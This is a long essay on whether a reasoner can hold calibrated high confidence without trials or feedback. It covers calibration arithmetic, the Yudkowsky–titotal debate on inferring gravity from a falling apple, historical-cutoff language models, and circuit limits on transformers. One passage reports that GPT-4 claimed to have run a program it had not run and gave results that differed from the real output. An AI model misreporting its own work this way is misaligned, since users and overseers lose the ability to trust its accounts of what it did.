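# Calibrated confidence in reasoning without iteration or feedback

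## What is being asked

Alex Zhu, who writes about aligning AI systems with human intentions, coined the term "zero-shot reasoning" in 2018 for the ability to get a piece of reasoning right at the first attempt, however novel or complicated it is. Zhu claimed that a reasoner with this ability is possible in principle, and that it could hold its conclusions with high and calibrated confidence, which means roughly that it would be right as often as it expected to be. He did not claim that anyone has the ability in general, but he thought people have some of it in pure mathematics, where a person can start from a few axioms, combine them in ways nobody has tried before, and end up confident of a theorem.

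The name is borrowed by analogy from machine learning, where "zero-shot" means performing a task without having seen examples of it. A commenter preferred "one-shot" because the reasoner gets one attempt. Zhu replied that he was counting failed attempts, of which there are none.

What people do most of the time Zhu called few-shot reasoning. Someone who plans something new and complex can usually get it right after a few rounds of iteration, and needs more rounds the less the new problem resembles earlier ones. Zhu pointed to software and rockets on both sides of the ledger. Engineers do ship enormous programs and do send spacecraft to other planets, often the first of their kind, but large programs reliably contain critical bugs and many spacecraft have exploded on the way up. To show what the stronger ability would look like, he imagined a superintelligent reasoner that could do the following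 with extremely high confidence:

- write, in assembly language (a notation close to the processor's own instructions), an operating system that matches Microsoft Windows in complexity and has no serious bugs, and do it without ever running the program;
- reach the surface of Mars with the first and only spacecraft it builds, having had a single day to observe Earth;
- amass a trillion dollars in three years.

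These feats are hard for different reasons. A program's behaviour follows from its text and the rules of the processor, and an engineer can have both before starting. The task is hard because it takes so much reasoning and because the engineer must say exactly what would count as a bug. The spacecraft depends on facts about Mars, such as the thickness of its atmosphere, which a day spent looking at Earth supplies only indirectly, if at all. The trillion dollars depends on how other people respond. It is the weakest of the examples, because three years of buying, selling and hiring bring in results every day, and a reasoner that adjusts to them is iterating. In a footnote on a related point, Zhu excluded running companies from the plans he wanted to see succeed at the first try, because companies require so much iteration.

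Zhu's "extremely high confidence" falls short of certainty, which he considered impossible. The world is partly unpredictable, and even a mathematician who checks a proof by machine has to trust the checking program and the axioms.

Zhu's interest in the question came from the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, though he presented the argument as his own. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, summarised it as an argument about an AI system that improves itself. Such a system has to judge each change to its own workings. Zhu thought that thinking very hard and going ahead if no objection turned up was too weak a standard, and he wanted something nearer to a proof, under plausible assumptions, that the change was good. Shah doubted that the system would need to reason this reliably without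 feedback, since it can usually make a change, look at the result and undo it. His objection leaves open whether anything could have that ability.

### Trials and steps

"Without iteration" can mean two things, and a reasoner can lack one kind of iteration while having plenty of the other.

One kind of iteration is the trial, an attempt carried out in the world whose result can guide the next attempt. An engineer launches a rocket, watches it explode, and changes a valve. The other kind happens inside the computation. A person who multiplies 4,817 by 6,293 on paper writes down partial products and uses them in later steps to reach the answer. Someone who had to answer at a glance would be working in a single pass, going from question to answer in a fixed number of stages without writing down and reusing any intermediate result. Neither person performs a trial, because nobody tells them their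 answer is wrong and lets them try again.

Zhu's reasoner lacks only trials. It may think for as long as it likes, use unlimited scratch paper, and discard any number of drafts of the operating system before handing one over. Zhu suggests that people might in principle write such a system by building it from components, with a proof for each component and for each way of combining them, which would take many steps of reasoning. A demonstration that no single pass could produce the operating system would therefore count against the much stronger claim that a reasoner could do without both steps and trials, but not against Zhu's claim.

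The reverse also happens, when someone takes few steps of reasoning but has had a lot of feedback. A strong chess player can pick a good move in a second with little deliberation, but has learned from thousands of finished games with known results. The player's speed doesn't show what they could do without those games.

An intermediate case is the reasoner who carries out trials in imagination, proposing a design, looking for a situation in which it fails, repairing it and looking again. This feels like trial and error and may follow the same routine, but what it can achieve depends on what the reasoner doesn't know. Someone who steps through a program by hand has in effect run it, and will find the same errors as a machine run would, provided that the rules of the processor are as written. This person's uncertainty is what the literature calls logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what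 follows from things one already knows, and more thinking can remove it. But thinking only draws out the consequences of what the reasoner believes, so it can't correct a wrong belief about the world that is consistent with all the others. If the designer of a Mars lander has the wrong figure for the density of the air, every imagined landing will share the mistake, even if all of them succeed.

### What the reasoner gets to find out

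Confidence raises the separate question of what outcome feedback the reasoner ever gets, meaning what it learns about whether its earlier conclusions turned out true. At least four situations are worth distinguishing, though people speak of having feedback or having none.

The most helpful kind of feedback is seeing outcomes on the same question. For example, a team whose rocket exploded builds the same rocket with a better valve, and its confidence in the second launch rests partly on what happened in the first. Zhu's definition excludes this case.

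A weather forecaster is in a different position. When she says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, she gets only one try at that forecast, but she can look up how often it rained on the other days when she said 70%. Her confidence rests on a long record of outcomes on similar questions. If "right at the first attempt" included cases like hers, zero-shot reasoning would be common. It is difficult because it must work on arbitrarily novel questions, and the more unusual a question is, the fewer earlier questions resemble it. Zhu tells the Mars engineer to build no other spacecraft, which removes the most obvious source of such a record.

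A reasoner who never sees outcomes may still have internal checks, which test a conclusion without any result from the world. A student can solve a problem again by another method and compare the answers, and a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. These checks give information, but they are weaker than outcomes when the two methods could share a fault, such as starting from the same wrong figure. They can be nearly as good as outcomes when the conclusion is a matter of logic, which is why mathematics is Zhu's favourite example.

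The last case is a reasoner who has one answer and a feeling of confidence in it, but no track record and no way to test either the answer or the feeling. High confidence is hardest to justify in this case, and most arguments that calibration without feedback is hopeless are strongest here.

Zhu did not say which of these situations his reasoner is in, only that it cannot try out the plan itself. The operating system example fits the situation with internal checks only. The spacecraft example is harder to place. A day's observation of Earth provides evidence, which is different from outcome feedback, but the observer could also use the day to get some feedback. It could predict where a shadow will fall in an hour, then check. By evening it would have a long record of small predictions that came true or failed. It is far from clear how well the observer could use that record to judge its confidence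 in a landing on another planet, because that depends on how much the two kinds of question have in common.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims are true. If a person is calibrated, 90% of the claims they hold with 90% confidence are true, and the same applies at every other confidence level they use. For example, suppose three people each state their confidence in each of the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true.

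| Person | Stated confidence | Claims held at that level | True among them | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Ben | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Ben | 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Cleo | 99% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Cleo | 10% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Cleo is not, because five of her 50 favoured claims are false, and at most one would be if her 99% were accurate. Most people would still rather take advice from Cleo than from Ada, because Ada says "60%" to everything. That figure is the base rate, the share of all the claims that are true, so it doesn't help anyone decide which claims to rely on.

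Ada lacks resolution, the degree to which confidence separates true claims from false ones. One common way to measure it is to group claims by confidence level, square the difference between the share true in each group and the base rate, and average the squares over all the claims. Ada has only one group, so its share equals the base rate and her resolution is 0. The shares in Ben's two groups are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the base rate of 0.6, so his resolution is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.09. Someone who sorted all 60 true claims from all 40 false ones would score 0.24, the maximum for this set.

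Cleo's resolution is also 0.09. She sorted the claims into the same groups as Ben but assigned the wrong probabilities to the groups. She could become calibrated just by saying "90%" instead of "99%" and "30%" instead of "10%", without getting better at judging individual claims. But to know that these are the right replacements, she needs outcome feedback on how many claims in each group were true.

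Zhu's phrase "calibrated high confidence" therefore means more than calibration. A reasoner could be calibrated by being modest, like Ada, or could have high and calibrated confidence by answering only easy questions. The words "arbitrarily novel and complex" rule out the second approach, since the confidence has to be both high and accurate on hard problems. Being good at solving such problems doesn't guarantee this. Zhu mentioned mathematicians he had met who find brilliant solutions but are careless about which of their solutions are correct.

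### Which claims to count

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, called the reference class, because whether a single claim turns out true or false can't show that 90% was the right confidence to have in it. A person can be calibrated over one class and badly off over another. Suppose that 30 of Ben's 50 claims at 90% were about arithmetic and 20 were about bridges, and that all 30 arithmetic claims were true but only 15 of the bridge claims were. He was right about 45 of the 50, or 90%, so he is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But he was right about only 75% of the bridge claims, and anyone relying on him about a bridge should use that figure and ignore the overall one.

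A conclusion unlike any before it could be placed in many different reference classes. A Mars landing planned from a day's observation could be grouped with all the conclusions the reasoner has held at 99% confidence, with first landings, or with plans based on one day of evidence. These classes might have very different success rates, and the last may have no other members.

Checking high confidence also requires a large class of claims. If two reasoners each make claims with 99.9% confidence, one may be right 99.9% of the time and the other only 99%. Assuming errors are independent, the first has about a 90% chance of making 100 claims without a mistake, and the second has about a 37% chance. A perfect record on 100 claims therefore does little to distinguish them, even though the second makes ten times as many errors in the long run.

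The right confidence in a claim also depends on how the reasoner arrived at it. Shah summarised an argument by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant that strong optimisation turns rare events into near certainties. For example, the largest of a million numbers drawn from a bell curve will almost surely lie more than four standard deviations above the average, where a single draw almost never lands. The same holds for a planner that drafts many plans and keeps one that looks sound. Suppose it drafts a million plans, of which ten would work, and its internal check passes every plan that works and one in 10,000 of those that would fail. The check is almost always right across all the drafts, but the planner acts only on plans that pass. About 100 bad plans pass along with the ten good ones, so a plan that has passed works only about 9% of the time.

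Even to give her dull answer of "60%", Ada must know, or guess correctly, that 60 of the 100 claims are true. She could estimate this by looking up the outcomes of a sample, or someone who has seen the outcomes could tell her. Without either, she can still get a base rate from how the set was put together. For example, if the set pairs every claim with its negation, such as "this spacecraft will land" and "this spacecraft will not land", exactly half the claims are true. She could then say "50%" throughout and be perfectly calibrated without learning a single outcome, but she would never have grounds for the high confidence that Zhu had in mind.

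## How much can be concluded from very few observations

A reasoner that gets no trials has only the evidence it starts with, which for Zhu's Mars engineer is one day of looking at Earth. The best-known argument that so little evidence could be enough is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night, stars across the sky begin to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as a string of binary digits, or bits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. The string seems to describe a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell.

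Physicists and cryptographers study the grid for years and are left with two theories. It is either a view of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid forces a major change to the equations of motion, but by the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as people expect. People discover that the grids are frames of a film sent by aliens, and they eventually understand the aliens well enough to trick them.

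Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence that updated its probabilities perfectly would be considering general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

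The story is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because its physicists get plenty of outcome feedback. They show students the first 32 rows of a grid and test the students' models on the other 224. They also learn from each new grid which of their theories were wrong. When they had only one grid, one of their two leading theories was false.

### How much a bit can rule out

Yudkowsky accepted that finite data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one more bit can remove at most half of the remaining probability. If the hypotheses predicting that the next star will brighten have a total probability of p, those predicting that it will dim have 1 − p. The star brightens with probability p, which removes a share 1 − p, and dims with probability 1 − p, which removes a share p. The expected share removed is therefore 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p is one half and is only about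 2% when p is 0.99.

At best, each bit of evidence halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so 40 bits can single out one among a trillion equally likely ones (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion). Observations are usually less decisive and only make the true hypothesis more likely relative to its rivals. If each bit doubles its odds, 40 bits bring a one-in-a-trillion hypothesis to roughly even odds, and another ten bring it to about a thousand to one. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, has more than seven million bits, so by this count three frames should be far more than enough to identify the true hypothesis.

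But most of those bits are predictable. A pixel surrounded by red pixels is probably red, and the second frame mostly repeats the first. A bit that the reasoner could already predict with 99% confidence supplies only about 0.08 bits of information on average. Once the reasoner has worked out that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, it can predict where the apple will be in the next frame. Other bits are unpredictable but irrelevant to gravity, such as random noise in the camera's sensor. Yudkowsky mentioned both exceptions himself.

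Yudkowsky's upper bound on what a reasoner could extract from data was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It treats every computer program that could output a sequence of observations as a hypothesis about where the observations come from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method discards every program whose output disagrees with the observations so far, then predicts the next one by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. No computer can carry this out, because it would have to search all possible programs. Yudkowsky's fictional civilisation falls far short of this bound.

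When two theories predict the same frames, Solomonoff induction keeps both programs, and the ratio of their weights never changes. If one program is 50 bits longer, it starts out about a quadrillion times less probable and stays that way until an observation fits one theory better than the other. The millions of bits about the apple are therefore evidence against a rival theory only if some of them would have been different had that theory been true.

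### A physicist's reply

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that video frames of the apple would not be enough. He granted the reasoner perfect mathematics and the ability to decode the image file, and he agreed that the first few images would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the marks near its middle would shift more than the marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would suggest acceleration. After that, he thought, the benefit of each new frame falls quickly, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20.

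Too many theories fit what the reasoner has seen in the video. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground could exert a constant force on everything, an unseen property like electric charge could pull objects down, or objects could accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, needs an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it and millions of times further away. Even a reasoner that thought of attraction couldn't tell from the video how the force changes with distance.

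Adding a second apple makes Newton's theory look worse, because the two apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. To show how weak their attraction is, titotal considered two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. The calculation is:

- force = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons
- acceleration = force / 0.1 kg ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared

His figure for the force was about right, but his figure for the acceleration, 2 × 10⁻¹², was about ten times too small. With the correct figure, each apple would drift about 13 ångströms in ten seconds instead of the one he gave (an ångström is roughly the width of a hydrogen atom). Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours instead of his five days.

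His conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 13 ångströms is about a millionth of a pixel. Over three frames of ordinary video, the apples would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

He thought the reasoner couldn't detect the gravitational attraction between two apples even by averaging over a huge number of videos, because of the air. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the force of attraction. Averaging would help if the gusts were random, but two apples side by side might change the airflow in a way that always pushes them slightly together. Someone who doesn't know about wind couldn't separate that push from gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a balance that responded to tiny twisting forces, and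 an enclosure to keep out draughts, a setup that a webcam wouldn't record by chance.

A webcam also couldn't detect the effects that separate Einstein's theory from Newton's. Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The reply gives the excess as 38 arcseconds per century, while Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the usual figure of about 43. Starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Observers needed telescopes to detect either effect. The blade of grass doesn't help, because its droop depends on its weight, density and stiffness, and the picture shows none of these.

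Near the beginning of the reply, titotal shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and asks the reader to look for a way to derive general relativity from them. He later reveals that both are computer graphics, from projects whose code includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

A reasoner that sees a picture of a falling apple has to allow for every kind of world in which the picture could appear, including worlds where an artist drew it. If it asserted general relativity with 99% confidence whenever it saw such a picture, it would be calibrated only if general relativity held in 99% of those cases, and it can't tell from the picture whether that is true.

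### Thinking of a theory and being confident of it

Yudkowsky could answer that he claimed less than titotal attributes to him. He wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity. Titotal took this to mean that it would give Newton's law a high probability and, after seeing the apple and the grass, give general relativity a fairly high one. Titotal defended this reading by arguing that merely writing down a theory is no achievement, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing anything.

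Several commenters on the reply defended the weaker claim. One argued that an observed force law that fits Newton's theory also fits Einstein's, so it isn't evidence for one over the other, and that people treat Newton's theory as the default only because they learn it first. A mind as familiar with the mathematics of curved spaces as we are with that of flat ones might find Einstein's equations as simple as Newton's.

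In response, titotal said that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The commenter answered that titotal was confusing a law that is short to state with a program that is quick to run, when Solomonoff induction favors only shortness.

The two ended up fairly close to agreement. He conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. But three frames of an apple don't supply that background. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement.

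Other commenters thought the pictures contained more evidence than titotal had allowed. They said apples and grass depend on chemistry, so a purely Newtonian world would have neither. When he pointed out that his apple was a fake and needed no chemistry, one answered that somebody must have made the fake, and that the reasoner could ask which laws of physics produce beings who make pictures of apples. This is a good reply, but it requires the reasoner to work out what kinds of life each possible set of laws would lead to, which would take a vast amount of computation even if the evidence is there.

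One commenter also argued from counting bits, guessing that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. Another pointed out that a program has to output the pixels, so it must describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and that description is far longer than the laws. A program with stranger laws but a simpler route from laws to pixels could be shorter overall, and Solomonoff induction would then give it more weight.

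The defenders are probably right that a reasoner with enough time could have general relativity on its list of theories. The spaceship in titotal's objection is close to the thought experiment Einstein used to get there. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts that he imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable from the inside. A clever enough observer could get that idea from a falling apple. But if nothing inside the lift separates the two explanations, the observer can't tell from the apple which is true. The reasoner would have a very long list, and could stay calibrated only by giving most of the theories on it very little probability. On this question, three frames can't justify the high confidence Zhu wanted.

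Physicists are in a similar position with quantum gravity today. As Science 2.0 notes, they have developed elaborate theories, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but have no experimental evidence for choosing among them.

### What a day on Earth leaves out

Zhu's engineer can learn more than the observer of the apple, since it has a day rather than three frames and might be free to choose what to measure. With good instruments, it could learn most of the physics that a flight to Mars requires. It could time falling weights, burn fuels, and repeat Cavendish's experiment.

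If the day includes looking at the sky through a telescope, the engineer could learn a lot about Mars as well. As the Earth turns, it carries an observer thousands of kilometres sideways, and the resulting shift of Mars against the stars gives its distance. The distance and the apparent size of the disc give the planet's diameter. Phobos, one of its moons, orbits Mars about three times a day, and the size and period of that orbit give the planet's mass. From the mass and diameter, the engineer can calculate the gravity at the surface. This example partly supports Yudkowsky's point that people underestimate how much they can learn from their data.

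The air is much harder to predict. Earth's atmosphere is a poor guide to that of Mars, because rocky planets differ so widely. The surface pressure on Venus is about 90 times Earth's, and on Mars it is less than a hundredth of Earth's. In the 1950s, after decades of observing Mars through telescopes, astronomers put its surface pressure at around 85 millibars. In 1965 the Mariner 4 probe sent its radio signal to Earth through the Martian atmosphere, and scientists found from the signal that the pressure was only about 5 millibars. The steady speed of a craft under a parachute is inversely proportional to the square root of the air's density, so a parachute designed for the older figure would have let its craft come down about four times too fast.

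Other facts are unavailable for simpler reasons. A telescope on Earth blurs everything on Mars smaller than roughly ten kilometres across, so it cannot show the one-metre boulders that can wreck a lander. The engineer also would not know whether a dust storm will be blowing when the craft arrives months later.

An engineer designing a craft to land on Mars could plan for a wide range of air densities and include instruments that measure conditions on the way down. The engineer's confidence would then depend on whether the range was wide enough, which data about Earth wouldn't show. Alternatively, the engineer could look up the figures in a library, but they are there because other people have already sent spacecraft to Mars, so the engineer would be relying on the results of their trials.

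### Models that stop before the discovery

Nobody can build the perfect reasoner of Yudkowsky's argument, but researchers can test whether a machine given what people knew before a discovery makes the discovery itself. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed judging AI systems by whether they can independently reproduce breakthroughs such as relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a version with a cut-off date of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. As *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the test, the tester would remove the theory from the training data, supply the earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and see whether the system invents similar principles.

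This is a much easier problem than the apple problem. By 1911 physicists knew about special relativity, electromagnetism, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had also published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a training set that included the German journal it appeared in would contain the first step of the answer.

Even so, some researchers doubt that language models could take the remaining steps. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, used general relativity as an example of a discovery made with scarce data. Newton's physics had passed very precise tests, and astronomers had attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to a hidden planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thought a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have added a planet too. He accepted that a language model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but thought it had no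 way to arrive at those assumptions. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes this limit as still debated, since AI systems have proposed hypotheses that laboratories later partly confirmed.

Michael Hla attempted such a test in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a language model with 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of old text. He then trained it further on physics texts and example conversations. For the version described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he added reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. The problems presented observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, and the model had to reason about why the old physics fails.

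Hla reported a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation for this version, without giving the scale, and recommended a later version as the best. The score doesn't show the model discovered anything. The rewards also complicate the test. Someone who knows modern physics chose them, so training may have given the model a kind of outcome feedback that no physicist had in 1900.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Hla noted in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, so he trained a separate, cleaner line. In *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* he described the added physics texts as running to 1905. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a model of Chinese texts from before 1424 whose maker later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents. Using a modern model instead doesn't solve the problem,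 because telling it to ignore recent knowledge doesn't reliably remove that knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

Several models now exist with cut-offs on either side of relativity.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Stated cut-off | Relative to Einstein's theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | before both |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion tokens | 1905 | before both |
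| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | after special, before general |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 | after both |

Hla also made *GPT-1905*. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has the cut-off closest to the one Hassabis proposed. Its makers built a set of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops in 1913. *Introducing talkie* describes the largest of the four models, which can't be used to test whether a model could discover general relativity because its training text includes writing from after the theory.

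These models are also small. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Those problems required known methods rather than new principles, and Astra learned from modern texts. If GPT-1900 fails to find relativity, there may have been too little evidence before 1900, language models may be unable to discover new principles of this kind, or this model may simply be too small.

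A success would be easier to interpret, but it still wouldn't show that the model's confidence was justified. For that, a tester would have to repeat the exercise for many discoveries and count all the theories the model was confident of, including the wrong ones. The same kind of reasoning can succeed in one case and fail in another. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune within a degree of where he predicted. In 1859 he used similar reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

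## What a single pass of computation can reach

A reasoner can have all the evidence it needs and still miss the conclusion because it hasn't done enough computation. Jonathan Marcus argued in *llms and computation complexity* (2023) that this happens to language models when they have to answer immediately.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by passing all the text so far through a fixed series of layers. Marcus compared two sentences for a model to complete. The first, "The richest country in North America is the United States of", takes no calculation. The second must end with the result of applying SHA-1, a procedure that scrambles any text into a 160-bit code, to "abc123" 500 times. The model does the same amount of work on both. Marcus concluded that it can't complete the second correctly, since otherwise it could solve every problem in the same fixed time, which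 is impossible.

He tested the idea on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It multiplied a 3×3 matrix (a grid of numbers) by itself by writing out the steps. When he asked for only the answer, every entry was wrong, though the entries had about the right number of digits. He also asked for four numbers from a list of 50 that add up to a given total. Without showing its work, GPT-4 gave a fourth number that wasn't in the list. When it could write more, it produced a program, wrote that it had run it, and gave four numbers that did add up to the total. A commenter doubted that GPT-4 could run programs, and when Marcus ran this one himself, he got a different set of four.

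Marcus suspected that GPT-4 had been lucky, because his numbers only went up to 100. There are 230,300 ways to choose four numbers from fifty but fewer than 400 possible totals, so hundreds of choices would have added up to a typical target.

A single pass has a fixed number of stages, but some problems require more successive steps as they get larger. Beyond some size, such a problem requires more steps than the pass has stages, so no fixed pass can solve every instance.

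The relevant measure is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. Marcus instead counted the total amount of work, which can be very different. Multiplying a 3×3 matrix by itself takes 27 multiplications, but none depends on another, so 27 people could do them at once and then add up the results. Serial depth therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 got the matrix wrong. SHA-1 is a better example because each application goes through 80 rounds, and each round starts from the result of the last. Applying it 500 times in a row therefore takes 40,000 sequential rounds, with no known shortcut.

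### Rearranging five objects

Complexity theorists often study serial depth with a simpler task, which is to follow five objects through a list of rearrangements. Put five cards in a row, A B C D E, and write each rearrangement as five digits that give the old place of each card in the new row. Under 23451, the new first card is the old second card, the new second is the old third, and so on, and the old first card goes to the end. Four rearrangements in a row might go like this:

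| Step | Rearrangement | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 23451 | B C D E A |
| 2 | 21345 | C B D E A |
| 3 | 14325 | C E D B A |
| 4 | 34512 | D B A C E |

Each row depends on the one above it, so applying n rearrangements one at a time takes n steps. But two rearrangements can be merged into one before any cards are moved. To merge steps 1 and 2, we use each digit of step 2 as a position in step 1 and copy the digit found there. Step 2 starts with 2, and the second digit of step 1 (23451) is 3, so the merged rearrangement starts with 3. The full result is 32451, which turns A B C D E into C B D E A in one step.

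Meanwhile, a helper can merge steps 3 and 4 into 32514 without knowing the row's order at that point. Merging the two results gives 42135, which turns A B C D E into D B A C E, as before. This took three merges but only two rounds, because two of the merges happened at the same time. With enough helpers, a list of 1,024 steps takes 10 rounds and a list of about a million takes 20. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so the number of rounds for n steps grows as log₂ n.

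Lookup tables can reduce the number of rounds further. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, so a table covering every list of four rearrangements would have 120⁴ entries, or about 207 million. Helpers with this table could merge four rearrangements at a time, cutting the ten rounds to five. A table for lists of ten would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. No known method keeps the number of rounds constant as the list grows without the number of helpers or table entries growing extremely fast.

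The problem is hard because order matters. Doing step 2 before step 1 gives A C D E B instead of C B D E A. If every rearrangement only shifted the whole row by some number of places, one could add up all the shifts at once and make a single large shift. Rearrangements of four or fewer objects break down into a few layers of sums like this, but those of five don't.

### Circuits and their depth

Theorists make these ideas precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes some bits as input and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which measures the successive steps. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a general method is a family of circuits, one for each length. Three classes of problems matter here:

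- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, using gates that take any number of inputs and test whether at least some number of them are on. Adding a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, as is multiplying two long numbers.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth that grows like log n.
- P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

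In TC⁰ and NC¹, the number of gates must also stay below some fixed power of n. Pairing neighbours puts the card problem in NC¹. In 1986 David Barrington proved that a shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a list of rearrangements of five objects. A constant-depth method for the cards would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists expect them to be different, but nobody has proved this, or even that P contains more than TC⁰.

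For some problems, pairing doesn't seem to help either. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by N, and repeating this many times. If N is the product of two large primes that the solver doesn't know, cryptographers conjecture that the squarings must be done one after another, however many processors are available. They have used this to design puzzles that can't be opened before a certain time.

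### What theorems say about transformers

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each layer updates the numbers for every token at the same time, using information from other tokens. Only the layers have to run in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass.

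If each number in a transformer has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant, then it can take at most nᶜ values, and a shallow circuit can hold a table of any function of it. The transformer combines information from all n tokens by summing, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount of depth, so a constant-depth circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

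If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer can track the cards through lists of every length in a single pass. If TC⁰ and P differ, none can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Both conclusions hold regardless of how long the transformer is trained or on what data.

The assumption about bits is fairly mild. For a text of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and real models mostly use 16- or 32-bit numbers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found a tighter limit for transformers that use a fixed number of bits regardless of text length and round after each addition. On long enough inputs, such a transformer can't tell in one pass whether a string contains an even number of ones.

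None of this applies to a model that reads its own output. In chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate text and reads it before answering, and each token it writes takes another pass through all the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the benefit depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the question, n. If the number grows in proportion to n, a transformer can follow the cards through lists of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

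Writing only about log n tokens adds little to what a model can compute in a single pass. A chain of log₂ n binary symbols has only n possible forms, so a circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every symbol follows from those before it. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that such short chains stay within the limits for a single pass.

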